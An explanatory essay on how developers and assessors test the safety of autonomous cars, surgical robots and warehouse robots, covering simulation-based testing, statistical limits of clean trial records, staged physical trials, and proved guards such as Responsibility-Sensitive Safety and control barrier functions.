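In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues described in *Nature* how to train simulated drivers to challenge a car while still giving an unbiased estimate of its crash rate. Because most driving is uneventful and teaches a learning program little, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, an approach they called dense reinforcement learning. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than plain sampling.

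Feng is also among the researchers behind a newer version, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, set out as a test that an independent organisation could run without access to the car's software. At each moment, the simulator scores every possible manoeuvre by nearby drivers, multiplying how likely it is by how likely it is to cause a crash. The driver with the highest total becomes more dangerous, and the others behave naturally. The weight of a run is the product of the changes at every step:

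w = Π P(uₖ | sₖ)/q(uₖ | sₖ)

where sₖ is the state of the traffic at step k and uₖ is what the surrounding drivers do. The simulated drivers also make human errors, such as briefly failing to notice a neighbouring vehicle. The researchers adjust the frequency of these errors until the mix of simulated crashes matches real crash records. This is a sensible answer to the problem of excessively careful simulated traffic.

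*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applied the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test site, the researchers estimated a crash rate of one every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had planned to test for. Autoware got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular position, and its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

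Finding those faults is stronger evidence for the method than the crash rate is. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, but some agreement is expected after calibration to crash records. Autoware also crashes so often that plain sampling could estimate its crash rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can measure a failure rate of one in a million.

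The comparison with people also depends on the human crash rate used. *TeraSim* (2025) earlier estimated 0.0042 crashes per mile for Autoware and 1.86 per million miles for human drivers, which made Autoware's crash rate about 2,000 times higher. The human figure changed more between the two papers than Autoware's did.

### Scenario coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that a maker has tested. The set grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, low sun and a parked van, give more than a million combinations, not counting differences in speed or distance.

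Liu and colleagues deal with this in a separate test of basic skills. To test how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in, they took the range of distances and relative speeds from 11,701 recorded examples and graded each combination by how hard the car would have to brake. They then picked 36 cases, choosing more from the dangerous end, and ran each three times. They assume a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. That is reasonable for braking, where a slightly shorter gap needs slightly harder braking. But the roundabout fault appeared only at a particular relative position, so a car could pass the neighbouring cases and still have it.

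A simulator that generates its worlds may also fail to produce what the tester asked for. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts requested, realised and valid evidence separately. For example, a tester might request 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian behind a van and get 800 that contain one. If the pedestrian moves like a person and does not pass through the van in 600 of those, only those 600 should count towards coverage.

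### Missed hazards and impossible ones

A search can find only failures that the simulator can represent. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every road user, so their simulated tests could not reveal when its cameras would have missed a pedestrian. Warner and colleagues changed where the other vehicle appeared to be but never made it disappear. These choices make tests easier to run and interpret, but they exclude some of the failures that matter most on real roads.

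A search can also produce hazards that no car could avoid, which a maker will want to discard. In the truck study, avoiding four of the nine varied collisions would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, and Warner and colleagues counted only the other five as planner failures. But whether a crash is avoidable depends on how far back the analysis starts. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 46 km/h, braking cannot prevent a collision, but the car would have stopped in time if it had approached the van at 26 km/h. Discarding that case would excuse the decision to approach at 46 km/h, which caused the crash. An assessor should ask to see the discarded cases and how fast the vehicle was going a few seconds before each hazard appeared.

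The real-world frequency of a generated hazard is often unknown. If a robotaxi hits 1% of simulated trucks that face the wrong way, its crash rate from this cause is 1% of the rate at which it meets such trucks. That rate could be once in a million miles or once in 100 million, and importance sampling can't determine which, because it needs the real-world probability P(x) to calculate the weights. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that failure rates can mislead when researchers give no evidence that the results reflect the real world. The 1% figure is still useful for comparing two versions of the software.

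#### Blind spots shared with the driver

A simulator can also have the same gaps as the software it tests. If a robotaxi's driving software mishandles one kind of hazard in 100, and an independently built simulator omits one kind in 100, about one kind in 10,000 will be both mishandled and missing from the tests. If the software and simulator learned from the same recordings, and the simulator omits half of the hazards that the software mishandles, that rises to one kind in 200, or 50 times as many. Running more simulations won't reduce that number.

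Waymo builds its driver, simulator and critic from one foundation model, so they are likely to share some gaps. The World Model may reduce this overlap because it is built on Genie 3, which learned from a wide range of outside videos. But Waymo used Gemini, another Google model, to train the part of its foundation model that interprets unusual scenes. If Gemini and Genie learned from many of the same videos, they may also share some gaps. Waymo's separate on-board check of the car's path provides some protection against mistakes that the driver, simulator and critic share.

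Lou Tiancheng, chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, raises a related problem in an article for KrASIA. Recordings of human drivers show how people respond to other people, but people may respond differently to a robotaxi. A simulator that learned only from human driving will miss any such difference, and Lou warns that more simulation may only amplify hidden errors. Lou proposes learning from driverless cars already on the road. Pony.ai has an interest in this remedy, but it is hard to see how else a developer could find out how people respond to robotaxis.

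### How developers check their test worlds

Developers commonly hold back some real recordings from training and test the simulator on them. Nvidia set aside 5,000 clips, balanced to include cyclists, snow, tunnels and accident scenes. Its simulator scored 95.5 in the first five seconds and 268.4 between 15 and 20 seconds on a measure of how far generated video differs from real video (lower is better). Makers therefore have more reason to trust short scenes than long ones. Held-out clips are a good way to detect a model that has merely memorised its training data, but they are less good for finding situations the recording cars never encountered, because they come from the same collection. Holding back a whole category, such as snow, would be a tougher test.

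Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, argues that developers should compare how a vehicle drives in a real scenario and in an identical simulated one. Matching overall statistics is weaker evidence because errors can cancel. If a real truck brakes hard for a merging car and gently for a traffic cone, and the simulated truck does the reverse, their overall braking statistics match even though the simulation is wrong about both events.

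The British company Wayve says that test results in its GAIA-3 simulator closely match those from real driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This is encouraging, but the claim is about driving in general, not the rare events that injure people.

An independent simulator is a better defence against shared blind spots. Nvidia has compared driving policies in a reconstructed simulator and a generated one. This can expose errors specific to either simulator, although the same company built both. The Autoware tests were more independent because university researchers built the simulator and treated the driving software as a black box. If a car hits the pedestrian in one simulator but not in the other, engineers know to stage that case on a test track. Matching results are weaker evidence if both simulators learned to model pedestrians from similar recordings.

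No accepted standard exists for deciding when a generated world is good enough for a safety case. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. The British government is funding DriveSafeSim, a project in which Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether models such as GAIA-3 can support formal safety evaluation (EVMagz).

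## Physical trials before release

Physical trials can expose mistakes that a machine's software shares with its simulator, because real tissue, tyres and cardboard behave the same way whatever the model predicts. Trials can also hurt people, so developers begin with tests in which a mistake would do little harm, using a foam pedestrian or a synthetic bowel, and remove protections as the results improve. Before each step they must judge whether the machine has succeeded often enough, and most published trials are much too small to show that a dangerous failure is rare.

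### How much a clean record proves

The earlier calculation for 300 clean encounters on a track works for any number n of independent trials. If a machine fails in a fraction p of them, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that brings the chance of n successes in a row down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

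| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A machine that fails 31% of the time would still succeed in all eight trials about one time in 20. The 31% is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. In Pathak and Muthusamy's test of box picking, each method had only four physical runs, so even four successes would have left a failure rate of 53% possible.

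The trials also have to be independent. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes tests of software that steers an endoscope through pig windpipes. Each version of the software made seven attempts on each of three windpipes, then did a second round on three more. If one version succeeded in all 21 attempts of a round, the formula would give a limit of 13% if n counted attempts (n = 21), but 63% if it counted windpipes (n = 3). The researchers treat the windpipes as the independent units, which is the right choice for predicting the next patient, because software that gets through a windpipe once will probably get through the same one again.

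Strictly, the trial count should restart whenever engineers change the software. If a robot fails on its 20th attempt and then succeeds 30 times after a software fix, only those 30 attempts are evidence about the fixed version.

### Driverless cars

#### On the track

On a closed track, a moving platform or belt pulls a soft dummy into the car's path, and foam targets shaped like cars stand in for other traffic. European consumer safety tests include a child dummy that comes out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. Operators time the dummy so that the car will hit it unless the car brakes.

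Suppose the dummy travels 2 metres between coming into view and reaching the middle of the car's path. At 5 km/h this takes 1.44 seconds. If T is that time, a car at speed v is a distance vT away when the dummy appears, so it stops in time if

vt + v²/2a ≤ vT, or v ≤ 2a(T − t)

With the half-second delay and braking rate used earlier, the car's highest safe speed is about 41 km/h. This falls to about 17 km/h if the dummy runs at 8 km/h. A car that passes the test with the slower dummy at 40 km/h would hit the faster one at about 30 km/h. A track team therefore learns more from varying the dummy's speed than from repeating one setting 300 times. The team can also introduce things that are probably new to the software, such as a wheelchair, a large umbrella or a van with mirrored sides.

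Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on the University of Michigan's Mcity track as well as in simulation. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in their test of basic skills. The test is weighted towards dangerous cases, so the share of scenarios passed doesn't show how often Autoware would fail in ordinary traffic.

Makers also use tracks to improve their simulations. In 2022, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described how the company tests whether its cars avoid collisions that other road users initiate. Engineers build simulations partly from sensor data recorded on a track, then compare the software's response with that of a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the hazard. This lets them vary a staged encounter without driving a car at a dummy each time. The recorded data makes the starting scene more trustworthy than a fully generated one, although the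 simulator still has to predict what follows.

#### With a safety driver

After track tests, companies put the car on public roads with a trained driver at the wheel. Before they do, they should show that the driver can always override the software and that the car can handle staged versions of the conflicts it is likely to meet on its route. On public roads, the car then encounters new, unplanned situations as often as they really occur.

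The safety driver protects people, but when the driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done otherwise, so Waymo's engineers simulate it. In a 2020 paper on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver, Matthew Schwall and colleagues reported 47 contacts with other road users or objects. Of these, 18 happened and 29 came from simulations of what would have followed if the driver had not taken over. Counting the simulated contacts is more honest than ignoring them, but the result depends on how the simulator models the other driver's reaction, which is the same weakness as in the left-turn example.

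#### Without one

Without a driver, the car must recognise when it can't continue and reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and staff elsewhere must be able to help if it is stranded. A low number of safety-driver takeovers per mile is weak evidence that the car can do its part, because the safety driver may step in before the car has to use its own fallback. The company can test the fallback directly on a track by blocking a sensor or cutting the data connection.

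Companies usually send their first driverless cars out empty or with employees on board. Waymo began driverless rides for employees in San Francisco in March 2022 and opened its service there to everyone in June 2024. It repeated the process for motorways, starting with employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and admitting the public in November 2025. A separate motorway trial makes sense because a clean record on city streets is little evidence that a car can merge safely at 100 km/h.

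The zero-failure bound also applies to miles driven. If 50 driverless cars each cover 100 miles a day for 20 days without a crash, the upper limit on their crash rate is three per 100,000 miles, or 30 per million, which is ten times the human rate of about three per million that Liu and colleagues used. The cars would need a million crash-free miles to bring the limit down to the human rate, and far more to support any conclusion about deaths. An early driverless trial can therefore reveal a serious problem but can't establish that the car is safer than a human driver.

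### Surgical robots

Surgical trials usually progress through some or all of the stages below.

| Stage | What it adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom, a synthetic model of the body | Repeatable anatomy that nobody can injure | Real tissue |
| Animal tissue outside the body (*ex vivo*) | Natural variation in shape and strength | Breathing, blood flow and surrounding organs |
| Cadaver | Whole anatomy | Blood flow and movement |
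| Live animal (*in vivo*) | Breathing, bleeding and healing | Human anatomy and disease |
| First patients | The conditions of real use | Enough patients to reveal rare injuries |

The developer should show on a phantom that a surgical robot completes the task without dangerous movements. Tests on animal tissue show whether the robot copes with differences between specimens, and tests on cadavers show whether its instruments can reach the target without straining the body wall. In live trials, the animals the robot operates on should heal as well as they would after a surgeon's operation. Trials on patients then need an ethics committee's approval, each patient's informed consent, and whatever the FDA or another regulator requires.

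#### One task at several stages

*Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) follows one robot through most of this sequence. A surgeon points at a section of bowel, and the robot grasps it, pulls it straight and holds it under tension. Two medical students and a surgical resident judged the final image of each attempt without knowing which software had controlled the robot.

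The robot, trained only on a phantom, succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts under familiar conditions. It then made five attempts under each of four new conditions: a new place to grasp, very dim light, artificial fat covering part of the view, and a different camera angle. It succeeded in 13 of these 20. The drop could easily be due to chance, and even five successes out of five under one condition would not rule out a failure rate of 45%.

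The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on real pig bowel outside the body. In two of the three failures, it completed the pull but had grasped two loops of bowel instead of one. A surgeon would want to know whether the second loop was damaged, though a developer interested in productivity might count these attempts as near successes. Based on these 15 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 44%.

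The live-pig results are preliminary examples without a reported success rate. Some attempts failed at the grasp, which Mazza and colleagues attribute to the software's lack of depth information. In the earlier phantom trials, a general-purpose robot model called SmolVLA made erratic and dangerous movements and failed all 20 attempts. Starting with a phantom exposed these failures without harming an animal.

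#### STAR

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was tested on live animals earlier, with more help. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with a suturing tool on one robotic arm and a camera on another. STAR had to join two ends of small bowel with stitches close enough together to prevent leaks. It worked through small openings while the bowel moved with the animal's breathing.

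STAR followed fluorescent markers on the tissue and timed its movements to pauses in breathing. Software proposed two suture plans, discarded plans that would make the tool collide with tissue, and left the choice to an operator. After each stitch the camera measured the bowel again, and if it had moved more than 3 millimetres, the system asked the operator to approve a new plan. This is a good way to use a model that soon goes out of date, because the robot checks its prediction before relying on it again.

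The researchers first compared STAR with expert surgeons on synthetic bowel. STAR joined five samples, while surgeons using hand-held instruments and surgeons controlling a da Vinci robot joined four each. STAR was the most consistent and accurate. It then operated on live pigs (four, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*), and the researchers followed them for a week.

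Saeidi and colleagues report that STAR completed more than 83% of the suturing task by itself, up from 57.8% in their earlier open-surgery system. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in the live animals it placed only 66.28% of stitches correctly at the first attempt. These are different measures, but the first-attempt rate shows how much the result still depended on an operator to notice a missed stitch and adjust the robot before it tried again.

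One component did transfer well. The network that detected pauses in breathing was right 91.5% of the time on synthetic bowel, across three distances and 11 marker orientations, and 90% of the time on images from live pigs. It had been trained on recordings of live pigs, so the live images were more like its training data than the synthetic bowel was.

#### SRT-H

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a da Vinci robot that operated on pig gallbladders outside the body, without markers or a person steering it. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, the middle part of a gallbladder removal. The Robot Report describes this as a sequence of 17 tasks lasting several minutes, whereas the team's robot had previously learned tasks that took a few seconds.

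The software has two networks. Every three seconds, one processes recent camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip or move the right arm. The other turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the training data came from about 17 hours of operations on 34 specimens. The operators also deliberately put the robot into bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how to recover.

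The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight test gallbladders, none of which had appeared in its training data. Most of the novelty came from differences between specimens. The team also added red dye to imitate blood, which was new to the software, and DOTmed reports that the team changed the robot's starting position. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), presents the dye test as a video demonstration. The dye changes how tissue looks but doesn't reproduce continuous bleeding from a cut vessel.

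The robot's clean record includes mistakes that it corrected. In one case, the clip applier moved towards both tubes at once until the language network redirected it. Such recoveries matter in a long procedure because small failure rates add up. A robot with a 99% chance of succeeding at each task would complete all 17 only 84% of the time. But a correction that works on isolated tissue may come too late in a patient who is bleeding.

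After eight successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, so even a 1% failure rate would affect 7,000 patients if robots did every operation. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would require 299 removals without a failure, and that limit would still apply only to healthy pig tissue in a laboratory. People also loaded the clips and changed the instruments, and the robot took about 41% longer than an expert surgeon. The result is strong evidence that a learned policy can carry out a long surgical sequence, but it tells us very little about how often the policy would injure someone.

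#### Live rabbits in 2026

Robotic arms controlled by a learned policy have since cut tissue in live animals. For *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues recorded surgeons removing rabbits' appendixes with ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. They used the recordings to train software for two robotic arms, one to grasp and lift the appendix and the other to cut it with an electric current.

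The researchers chose among 31 designs by running each one 16 times in a physics simulator. Choosing the design that best reproduced the surgeons' recorded movements would have been a mistake, because accuracy and safety did not improve together. As the researchers allowed more of the vision network to adapt, the average error in reproducing those movements fell slightly, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained too far from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

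The chosen design then ran on a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes without such a violation. However, the software meant to track the operation's progress jumped to the final phase, typically within 11 seconds, because the camera images differed from those it had been trained on. In the live trials, the surgeon therefore pressed a key to tell the robot when each phase began. Intermediate trials are meant to catch errors like this one, which could have started the cut too early in a live animal.

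Yee and colleagues retrained the policy on 849 recordings from four live rabbits and tested it once on each of four others. It completed three appendectomies. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation. In two of the three successes, two of the six measurements of the instruments' starting position were outside the range in the training recordings, so the animal was not the only thing new to the policy.

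With one failure in four rabbits, the true failure rate could be as high as 75%. Excluding the fourth rabbit because the policy never touched it lowers that limit only to 63%. The simulator had predicted violations in 19% of runs, and if that rate were right, three clean runs would happen about half the time. The live trial is therefore too small to show whether the simulator overestimated the violation rate, although the cadaver sessions suggest it did.

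STAR worked on live tissue with markers and a fixed procedure, SRT-H ran without a surgeon on dead tissue, and the rabbit study combined a learned policy with live tissue but left the timing to a surgeon. None of these projects has reported an operation on a patient. Other recent results depended heavily on the task. In *ProCut* (2026), a robot succeeded half the time in cutting chicken skin along a hand-drawn line after a person had pulled the skin tight. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026), Gao, Chu and colleagues automated only the camera and kept it working throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs. Camera control is a sensible function to automate early, because the surgeon usually has time to stop if the camera is badly aimed, which may not be true of a blade.

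An operation on a live animal doesn't always test a robot's autonomy. In a 2026 trial, humanoid robots removed a pig's gallbladder, but surgeons controlled them remotely (American College of Surgeons, *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery*, 2026).

### Warehouse robots

Grasp trials usually start with a bin of objects that the robot's software has not seen. In 2019 Jeffrey Mahler and colleagues described Dex-Net 4.0, which chose between a suction cup and a two-fingered gripper. It cleared bins of up to 25 unfamiliar objects with more than 95% reliability, at over 300 picks an hour. A 5% failure rate at that speed would mean 15 failed picks an hour, most of which would only waste time. A safety test therefore has to record separately how often the robot drops something heavy or pulls over a stack.

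The buyer then runs acceptance tests, often first at the supplier's factory and again after installation. Suppose the contract allows one dropped item per 1,000 picks. About 3,000 picks without a drop would support that figure, which takes five hours at 600 picks an hour. But if the supplier tests the robot on the same 30 products 100 times each, the result is much weaker evidence about the rest of the stock. Even if the 30 products were a random sample, the robot could always drop up to 9.5% of all products, or 4,750 in a warehouse with 50,000. The buyer should therefore choose the items and include leaking bottles, torn cartons and bags that change shape.

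Tests on site can also reveal hazards from the building, such as glare on a camera or a slippery floor. Before a pilot, the integrator should measure the robot's stopping distance with its heaviest permitted load and check that falling boxes can't reach an aisle. The pilot then runs on part of the floor, with real orders and a way to keep people clear of the robot.

Nicolas Hudson and colleagues at Amazon reported a large trial of this kind in *Stow* (2025). Their robot pushes goods aside on crowded fabric shelves and inserts new items into the gaps. It completed more than 500,000 placements in a working warehouse, at about the speed and packing density of human workers. It worked mainly on high shelves, which spares people from reaching overhead. Nobody arranged the shelves for the robot, so the normal variation in stock presented it with new situations. If a particular kind of accident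 had never happened in 500,000 independent placements, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate would be about six per million placements. Changes in stock after the trial would make that estimate less reliable. No trial of a surgical robot has been nearly as large.

### The ethics and cost of staging danger

Warehouse hazards are the easiest to stage safely. An engineer can put bottled water on top of crisps, soak the cardboard and let the robot pull the stack down in an empty room. The main losses are broken goods and the time needed to rebuild the stack, so a maker has little excuse for not running this test.

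Track tests are slower. A crew that stages an encounter every ten minutes completes 48 in an eight-hour day. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean encounters, or 625 working days, for one type of hazard and one version of the software. Dummies also can't reproduce how people react to a car, and it would be wrong to ask a volunteer to step out in front of one. Researchers can avoid some of the danger by driving a real car on an empty track while its software receives simulated traffic. The car physically brakes and steers, but its cameras aren't used to detect the simulated pedestrian.

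Live-animal trials raise a conflict between the need for large samples and animal welfare. In 1959 William Russell and Rex Burch proposed that scientists should replace animals where possible, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering. Under those principles, nobody would approve using 299 rabbits to show that a robot fails less than 1% of the time. Yee and colleagues collected many recordings from each animal by rehearsing the cut without current and dividing the appendix only once, at the end. This reduced the number of animals needed for training, but repeated test runs on one animal would not be independent. The case for using live animals is stronger for studying bleeding and healing, which no phantom reproduces well, than for building up a long record of successes.

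Patients can consent to a first trial of a surgical robot, and doctors can choose those most likely to benefit, but pedestrians near a test car haven't agreed to take part. Defenders of early road trials answer that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 that introducing driverless cars when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver would save more lives over time than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The argument is persuasive if the cars are 10% safer. A company about to remove its safety drivers can't yet know that from physical trials, so it must justify exposing the public to the risk in another way, such as by keeping speeds low, using few cars and being ready to stop the trial after the first serious failure.

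## Mathematical proof and run-time monitors

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that road testing can't show that a car meets their target of less than one death in a billion hours of driving. They calculate that a billion hours at 30 miles an hour comes to 30 billion miles. By the rule of three, even driving that far without a death would only support an upper limit of three deaths in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving technology supplier Mobileye, wanted to replace much of this testing with mathematical proof.

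Nobody can yet prove much about a neural network as large as a robotaxi's, so engineers put a small program around it and prove properties of that program instead.

### A simple guard around a complex planner

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design called the Simplex architecture. A learned controller normally runs the machine. A run-time monitor watches it, and a switch can pass control to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. In a robotaxi, the simple controller might only brake the car in its lane. A variant, called a shield or safety filter, keeps the learned controller in charge but changes an unsafe command to a similar safe one.

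The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. On the figures used earlier, a car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the car covers another 1.4 metres between checks, so the monitor must take over when an obstacle is a little more than 24 metres away. If the monitor waited for the learned planner to make an obvious mistake, it would often act too late.

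Waymo's cars have a guard of this general kind, an on-board validation layer that checks their paths. Besides a path, the driving model outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road, and Waymo says these structured outputs are one reason the validation is possible. Software can check whether a path crosses a listed pedestrian, but it would have trouble checking a path against the unlabelled numbers inside a network. Waymo's account doesn't include the layer's rules or how often it rejects a path, so an outsider can't judge how much protection it adds.

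### Can anyone assure a learned picture of the road?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that safety has to come from guards because nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned model of the world. In a simple control system, engineers write the predictive model as equations and can explain why it works. A self-driving car uses trained neural networks to build much of its model from camera and lidar data. Engineers can't explain what the networks' millions of weights do, and tests cover only a small fraction of possible scenes. The car also has to infer the scene from an image, and different scenes can produce the same image.

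*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) suggests that a network may misclassify several images that closely resemble one it classifies correctly. Its evidence is adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies after someone has changed a few pixels. Many researchers treat these as a security problem, but the paper treats them as a sign of a more general weakness. If the paper is right, passing a test on one scene is weak evidence that the network will correctly classify another that looks almost the same.

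Some guards avoid the problem because they don't need a learned picture. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. Ordinary navigation software can locate the drone, and ordinary guidance software can turn it back. The scanner on a warehouse robot works similarly. A city robotaxi is harder to guard because the guard has to locate pedestrians.

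For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend layers of protection. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency brake with a simple radar would treat the box as an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment, which could cause a rear-end collision. A middle layer, with its own learned model, could detect the box earlier as an unidentified object and move the car into another lane. The middle layer doesn't need very strong assurance, because its job is to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake. If the brake fails once in 10,000 uses and the car needs it every 100 hours, it fails about once in a million hours. A middle layer that dealt with nine in ten of those events would improve this to once in ten million hours, as long as the events it missed weren't also the ones in which the brake fails.

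A well-understood guard also needs less testing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical method that combines test results with earlier confidence in the design. If engineers are already 95% confident that a component has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. About 10,000 hours of testing could support 100,000 hours of use in the first year, and that year's record would support use in the next. The driving-safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider the risk tolerable because the required confidence is adequate in every period.

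Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is strong against claims that a neural network fails only once in a billion hours, but weaker against modest claims, such as one failure in 1,000 demands, which a maker can test directly. They describe a spectrum between trusting only the guards and trusting the trained network, and they accept that a self-driving car needs some of both.

### A following distance with a proof

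Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced the best-known proved rules for driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS breaks its aim down into concrete conditions that software can check.

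The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a while it reacts, then brakes at only b, and the front car brakes as hard as B.

Suppose two cars, one behind the other, are both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during its 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes at 4. It covers 10.25 metres while reacting, by which time it is moving at 21 metres per second, and another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the initial gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

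The proof is by induction. The car sets off with a safe gap. If the gap ever shrinks to d, the car must brake at b or harder after its reaction time, and the definition of d guarantees that it will either regain a safe gap or stop without a collision. The car is then back in a safe position, and the same argument applies for the rest of the journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formally verified theorems for cars moving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane.

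If a slippery surface halves the rear car's braking to 2 metres per second squared, the safe gap grows to about 96 metres. If the software still assumes 4 metres per second squared, it will keep a gap of 40 metres, and when the front car brakes hard the rear car will hit it at about 53 km/h. The proof no longer applies because its braking assumption is false on this road, even though the algebra is correct and the software has no bug.

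| Own braking | Braking of the car ahead | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 96 m |
| 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 21 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 0 m by the formula; 1.9 m in fact |

Under this rule, the danger comes from a difference in grip between the two cars. The third row shows that a slippery road isn't dangerous in itself if both cars slide equally. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes how the difference can arise on a single road, when the front car brakes on a strip that traffic has cleared of snow and the car behind has its wheels slightly to one side, on ice. For cars at 90 km/h, the paper's calculated gaps range from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on the two cars' braking.

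Koopman and colleagues also found the error in the last row. The original proof assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes. If its brakes are better, the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their final positions. In the example, the rear car closes the gap by 0.75 metres while reacting and by another 1.1 metres before its better brakes take effect. The error is small and the researchers supplied a corrected formula, but it was found only when outsiders checked the published proof.

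A car designed always to assume the worst would leave hundreds of metres in front of it even on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues instead propose dividing the operational design domain into many small pieces, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, with engineers proving a safe gap for each. (Intel funded their work while also using RSS in its test cars.) The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified which piece it is in, and indirect clues can help with that. A car should treat a bridge in near-freezing weather as icy before it detects ice, and a ball rolling into the street as a sign that a child may follow.

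*VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to adapt the safety limits to the surroundings. This would allow shorter gaps on good roads, but the proof then depends partly on a learned judgement, which the guard was meant to avoid. A maker could reduce this risk by letting the network lengthen the gap but never shorten it below a fixed value.

The guarantee also depends on how other people drive and what the car detects. For two cars approaching each other in one lane at 20 metres per second each, the rule requires a gap of about 131 metres if both can brake at 4 metres per second squared, but a drunk driver on the wrong side of the road may not brake at all. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the rule can't be guaranteed if the car doesn't detect the vehicle in front. Shalev-Shwartz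 and colleagues want regulators to set the braking and reaction figures. That would be better than letting each maker choose its own, but braking also depends on road friction, which regulators can't control.

### Barriers and reachable sets

A control barrier function applies the same kind of reasoning continuously. Engineers choose a function h that is positive where the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the danger zone. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

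dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a constant. The machine may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge it can't move any further in.

A surgical robot cutting near a blood vessel might have a no-go zone that extends 3 millimetres from the vessel. The filter limits the blade's approach speed to αh, where h is the distance from the blade to the edge of the zone and α is 2 per second in this example. The limit is 10 millimetres per second when the blade is 5 millimetres from the zone, 2 millimetres per second at 1 millimetre, and zero at the edge. If the learned planner commands a faster approach, the filter substitutes the closest permitted movement. It does not restrict sideways movement.

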